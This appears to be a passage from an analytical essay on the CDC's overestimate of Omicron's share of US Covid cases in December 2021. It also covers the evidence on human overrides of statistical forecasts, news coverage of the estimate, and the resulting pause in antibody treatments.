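On 4 January, the CDC estimated that Omicron's share had risen from 77% to 95.4% in the week ending 1 January. Its next weekly review reported an average of 315,851 daily cases up to 29 December and 586,391 up to 5 January. These figures imply that Delta cases fell by 63%, about the same drop as the 73% estimate implied. But the 95.4% estimate was probably only a percentage point or two too high, because Lambrou and colleagues found that Omicron passed 95% in the week ending 8 January.

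The implied fall is so large partly because Delta's share was already small, which magnifies the effect of any error in that share. At the lower end of the CDC's interval, 92.9% Omicron, Delta would have fallen by only 43%. The case counts were also unreliable over the holidays, as a CDC spokesperson pointed out. A person could take both facts into account, but a program could do so only if its developers had anticipated them.

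The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of this kind of knowledge in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible forecaster would abandon the equation. It has no term for broken legs because none occurred in the hundreds of cases used to build and test it. The forecaster can use the doctor's report because it is common knowledge that people with broken legs don't move around much.

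In December 2021, the decisive fact that the regression couldn't account for was probably that laboratories were sequencing likely Omicron samples first. Health departments knew this.

### People see too many broken legs

Meehl mostly argued against letting experts overrule a model, though his example seems to support it. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that experts who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions. They describe a study by Leli and Filskov in which a statistical rule for diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction identified 83% of new cases correctly, while experienced clinicians identified 58%. When the clinicians could also see the rule's result, they improved to 75%, so they would have done better to accept it every time.

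*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies, mostly from medicine and psychology, and found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate than human judgement on average. Humans did clearly better in only a small minority of the studies.

Overruling a model is risky because the reviewer can spoil good outputs. Suppose a model goes badly wrong in 20 of 1,000 outputs, and a reviewer catches 18 of them. If the reviewer also spoils 2% of the 980 good outputs, that adds nearly 20 new errors, more than the 18 caught. To break even, the reviewer has to leave more than 98% of the good outputs alone. An absurd output often does more harm than an ordinary mistake, which loosens this limit but doesn't remove it.

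### What happens when people adjust forecasts

Much of the best evidence on human checks comes from companies that forecast demand for their products, because their staff routinely adjust the computer's forecasts and soon learn what customers bought. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of them, the adjustments improved accuracy on average.

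Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often did harm. A planner who makes a large change usually has a reason, such as the loss of a big customer, while small changes are often tinkering. Downward adjustments were also much more likely to help than upward ones, which more often went in the wrong direction, apparently because the planners were too optimistic.

More recent work with better algorithms has found a similar pattern. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) studied planners at a large retailer. The planners' large upward adjustments were common but often inaccurate, while their large downward ones were rarer and generally more accurate.

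Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where merchants could overrule a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profit by about 6% overall, but increased it for products whose sales were still growing. This fits Meehl's example, since past data are a worse guide to a new product than to an old one.

Epidemic forecasts give more mixed results. In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) found that volunteers' combined forecasts beat a combination of models for cases but not for deaths. The volunteers made their own forecasts instead of adjusting a model's, so the study shows only that people can sometimes add useful information.

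A correction to the 73% estimate would have been large and downward, which is the type of correction with the best record. But sales planners have reasons for optimism that epidemiologists don't, so downward corrections may not have the same advantage in epidemiology. The advantage of large corrections seems more general, which is a reason not to let reviewers make small changes to every estimate that looks slightly off.

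How an organisation asks for adjustments matters too. Goodwin (2000) found in an experiment that requiring people to give a reason for changing a statistical forecast reduced harmful changes without discouraging useful ones. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, suggest asking people how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information missing from its data, instead of asking for their own forecast. This made predictions more accurate in their experiments, because people introduce random errors when they reprocess data the algorithm has already used. At the CDC, the question would have been how much to allow for selective sequencing, and an honest answer might have been that the adjustment should be large but that nobody knew how large.

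Human review also takes time. A team can send 21,840 numbers to the variant hub in a week, and spending five seconds on each would take a reviewer about 30 hours. An agency can have people check its headline numbers, but not all its local ones.

### How the estimate became a fact

News outlets soon reported the 73% estimate without its interval. The Associated Press story that WHYY published under the headline *Omicron sweeps across nation, now 73% of U.S. COVID-19 cases* opened with the figure alone. Michigan Public carried a report that Omicron had been "detected" in 12.6% of sampled cases the week before, although that number was also a projection.

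The CDC had blurred the same distinction in its review of 17 December. It first wrote that its projections "predict" a share of 2.9% for Omicron, then stated as fact that Omicron "accounted for 2.9%" of circulating viruses.

Some reports of the correction were also confused. Medical Xpress described the new 59% estimate as a sharp drop from 73%, but the two figures were for different weeks, and the CDC now thought Omicron's share had more than doubled from one week to the other. Michigan Public's *The CDC slashes estimates of omicron's prevalence in the U.S.* gave the correct comparison but mentioned only one end of the interval for the latest week.

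Amesh Adalja of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Audacy that people often make decisions based on headlines "rather than the small print". He was worried about hospitals that had stopped giving certain antibody treatments.

### The pause in antibody treatments

Three antibody treatments were in use for people who already had Covid. Those from Eli Lilly and Regeneron worked against Delta but probably not against Omicron. The third, sotrovimab, seemed to work against both but was scarce. Doctors had to give the treatments early, before sequencing could show which variant a patient had, so the choice depended on how common each variant was.

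On 23 December 2021, the federal government paused further allocations of the Lilly and Regeneron drugs "pending updated data from the CDC", according to the FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update* (2021). The stated reason was laboratory evidence that the drugs were unlikely to work against Omicron. The notice does not mention the 73% estimate, though BioPharma Dive reported the pause and the estimate together. The estimate probably influenced the decision, because the laboratory results alone would not justify withholding the drugs while most patients had Delta.

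On 29 December, after the CDC's revision, the government said it would withhold the drugs only where Omicron exceeded 80% of cases. Congressman Chip Roy (2021) quoted the new rule that day in a letter of complaint, which misstated the original estimate as 77%. On 31 December, the government let every state order both drugs again, according to *Distribution and Administration of COVID-19 Therapeutics* (2022), a presentation by ASPR, the federal office in charge of distribution. The two drugs made up half of the 197,386 treatment courses allocated for the following week.

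In the same presentation, the office claims that the government "never paused allocation" of the drugs to any region, which contradicts the FDA's notice. The office may have meant that the pause ended before any region missed a scheduled delivery, but by then hospitals and states had acted on the announcement. Texas had advised providers on 23 December to consider pausing the Lilly drug, according to DSHS's *COVID-19 Therapeutics Provider Weekly News Digest*. Maryland told its treatment sites to stop using both drugs.

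Ron Elfenbein, who ran two antibody clinics in Maryland, told Fox News that he had cancelled infusions for about 250 people and that the CDC's error would lead to deaths. The CDC estimated that Omicron made up 57.7% of cases in Maryland's region in the week ending 25 December, so about 105 of the 250 may have had Delta. If Omicron's share in the region was closer to the later national figure of 77%, about 60 may have had Delta. Those patients lost a treatment that might have kept them out of hospital, but nobody seems to have counted how many became seriously ill.

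Fox News also reported that Delta caused 77% of cases when the pause began. That figure came from the revised estimate for the previous week, which was badly wrong. The CDC later estimated that Omicron made up 77% of cases in the week of the pause. The 73% estimate was therefore about right nationally by the time the government acted, though it was a poor guide to places where Omicron had arrived late.

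Even if the 73% figure had been correct, about a quarter of patients could still have benefited from the drugs, so the figure would not have settled the question. That benefit might have justified giving the drugs to people at high risk who had no alternative. In January, the government took roughly this position for regions where Delta still made up a significant proportion of cases. It stopped distributing the drugs on 24 January, when Omicron exceeded 99% of cases, according to IHS's *FDA Limits Use of Bamlanivimab/Etesevimab and REGEN-COV* (2022).

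Minnesota's experience shows that a good human check may not change the decision. The CDC estimated that Omicron had caused 92% of recent infections in the region that includes Minnesota. The Star Tribune's *Minnesota dials back COVID-19 antibody strategy* (2021) reports that Ruth Lynfield, the state epidemiologist, thought this was too high for Minnesota and put the share at about 20% at the end of the previous week. But she thought Omicron had since become dominant, and health systems suspended both drugs anyway. With a doubling time of 3.2 days, Omicron's share would have been only about 40% by then. The state expected its infusion capacity to fall from as many as 3,000 a week to under 1,000.

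### Labels, switches and reviews

The easiest remedy is a better warning. In its review of 17 December, the CDC noted in a footnote that recent estimates might be unstable, but it gave no interval for the 2.9%. In the January review, it printed the interval beside the estimate. This takes little work and makes the interval harder to miss, but it probably wouldn't have been enough in December, when reporters could already find the interval for the 73% estimate and mostly left it out. A specific warning that the estimate implied an implausible collapse in Delta would have been harder to ignore, but someone would have had to check for that before writing it.

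The CDC's website also had a switch to hide the projections. The switch helps researchers who want only measured shares, but a reader who used it on 20 December would have seen Omicron at under 1%. Hiding projections by default would have prevented the headlines about 73%, but it would also have made Omicron look rare just as it was taking over.

A review triggered by large revisions seems more promising. When the 73% estimate was published, the previous week's estimate was revised from 2.9% to 12.6%. That multiplied the odds of Omicron by almost five, a clear sign that the model's last projection had failed. If a review had been required whenever a revision changed the odds by a factor of three or more, someone would have looked at the 73% before it was published.

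The same rule would have triggered a review on 28 December, when the CDC cut the 73.2% estimate to 22.5%, and again a year later for XBB.1.5, so it would have risked delaying corrections as well as errors. The agency could reduce that risk by publishing on schedule regardless of the reviewer's opinion. The reviewer could add a warning or withhold a number, but not replace it with one they preferred. This would also reduce the suspicion of manipulation that worried BLS.

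The human check would still need someone to be at work. On 17 December, the CDC told readers that its weekly review, in which staff explained the latest figures, would not appear on 24 or 31 December because of the holidays.
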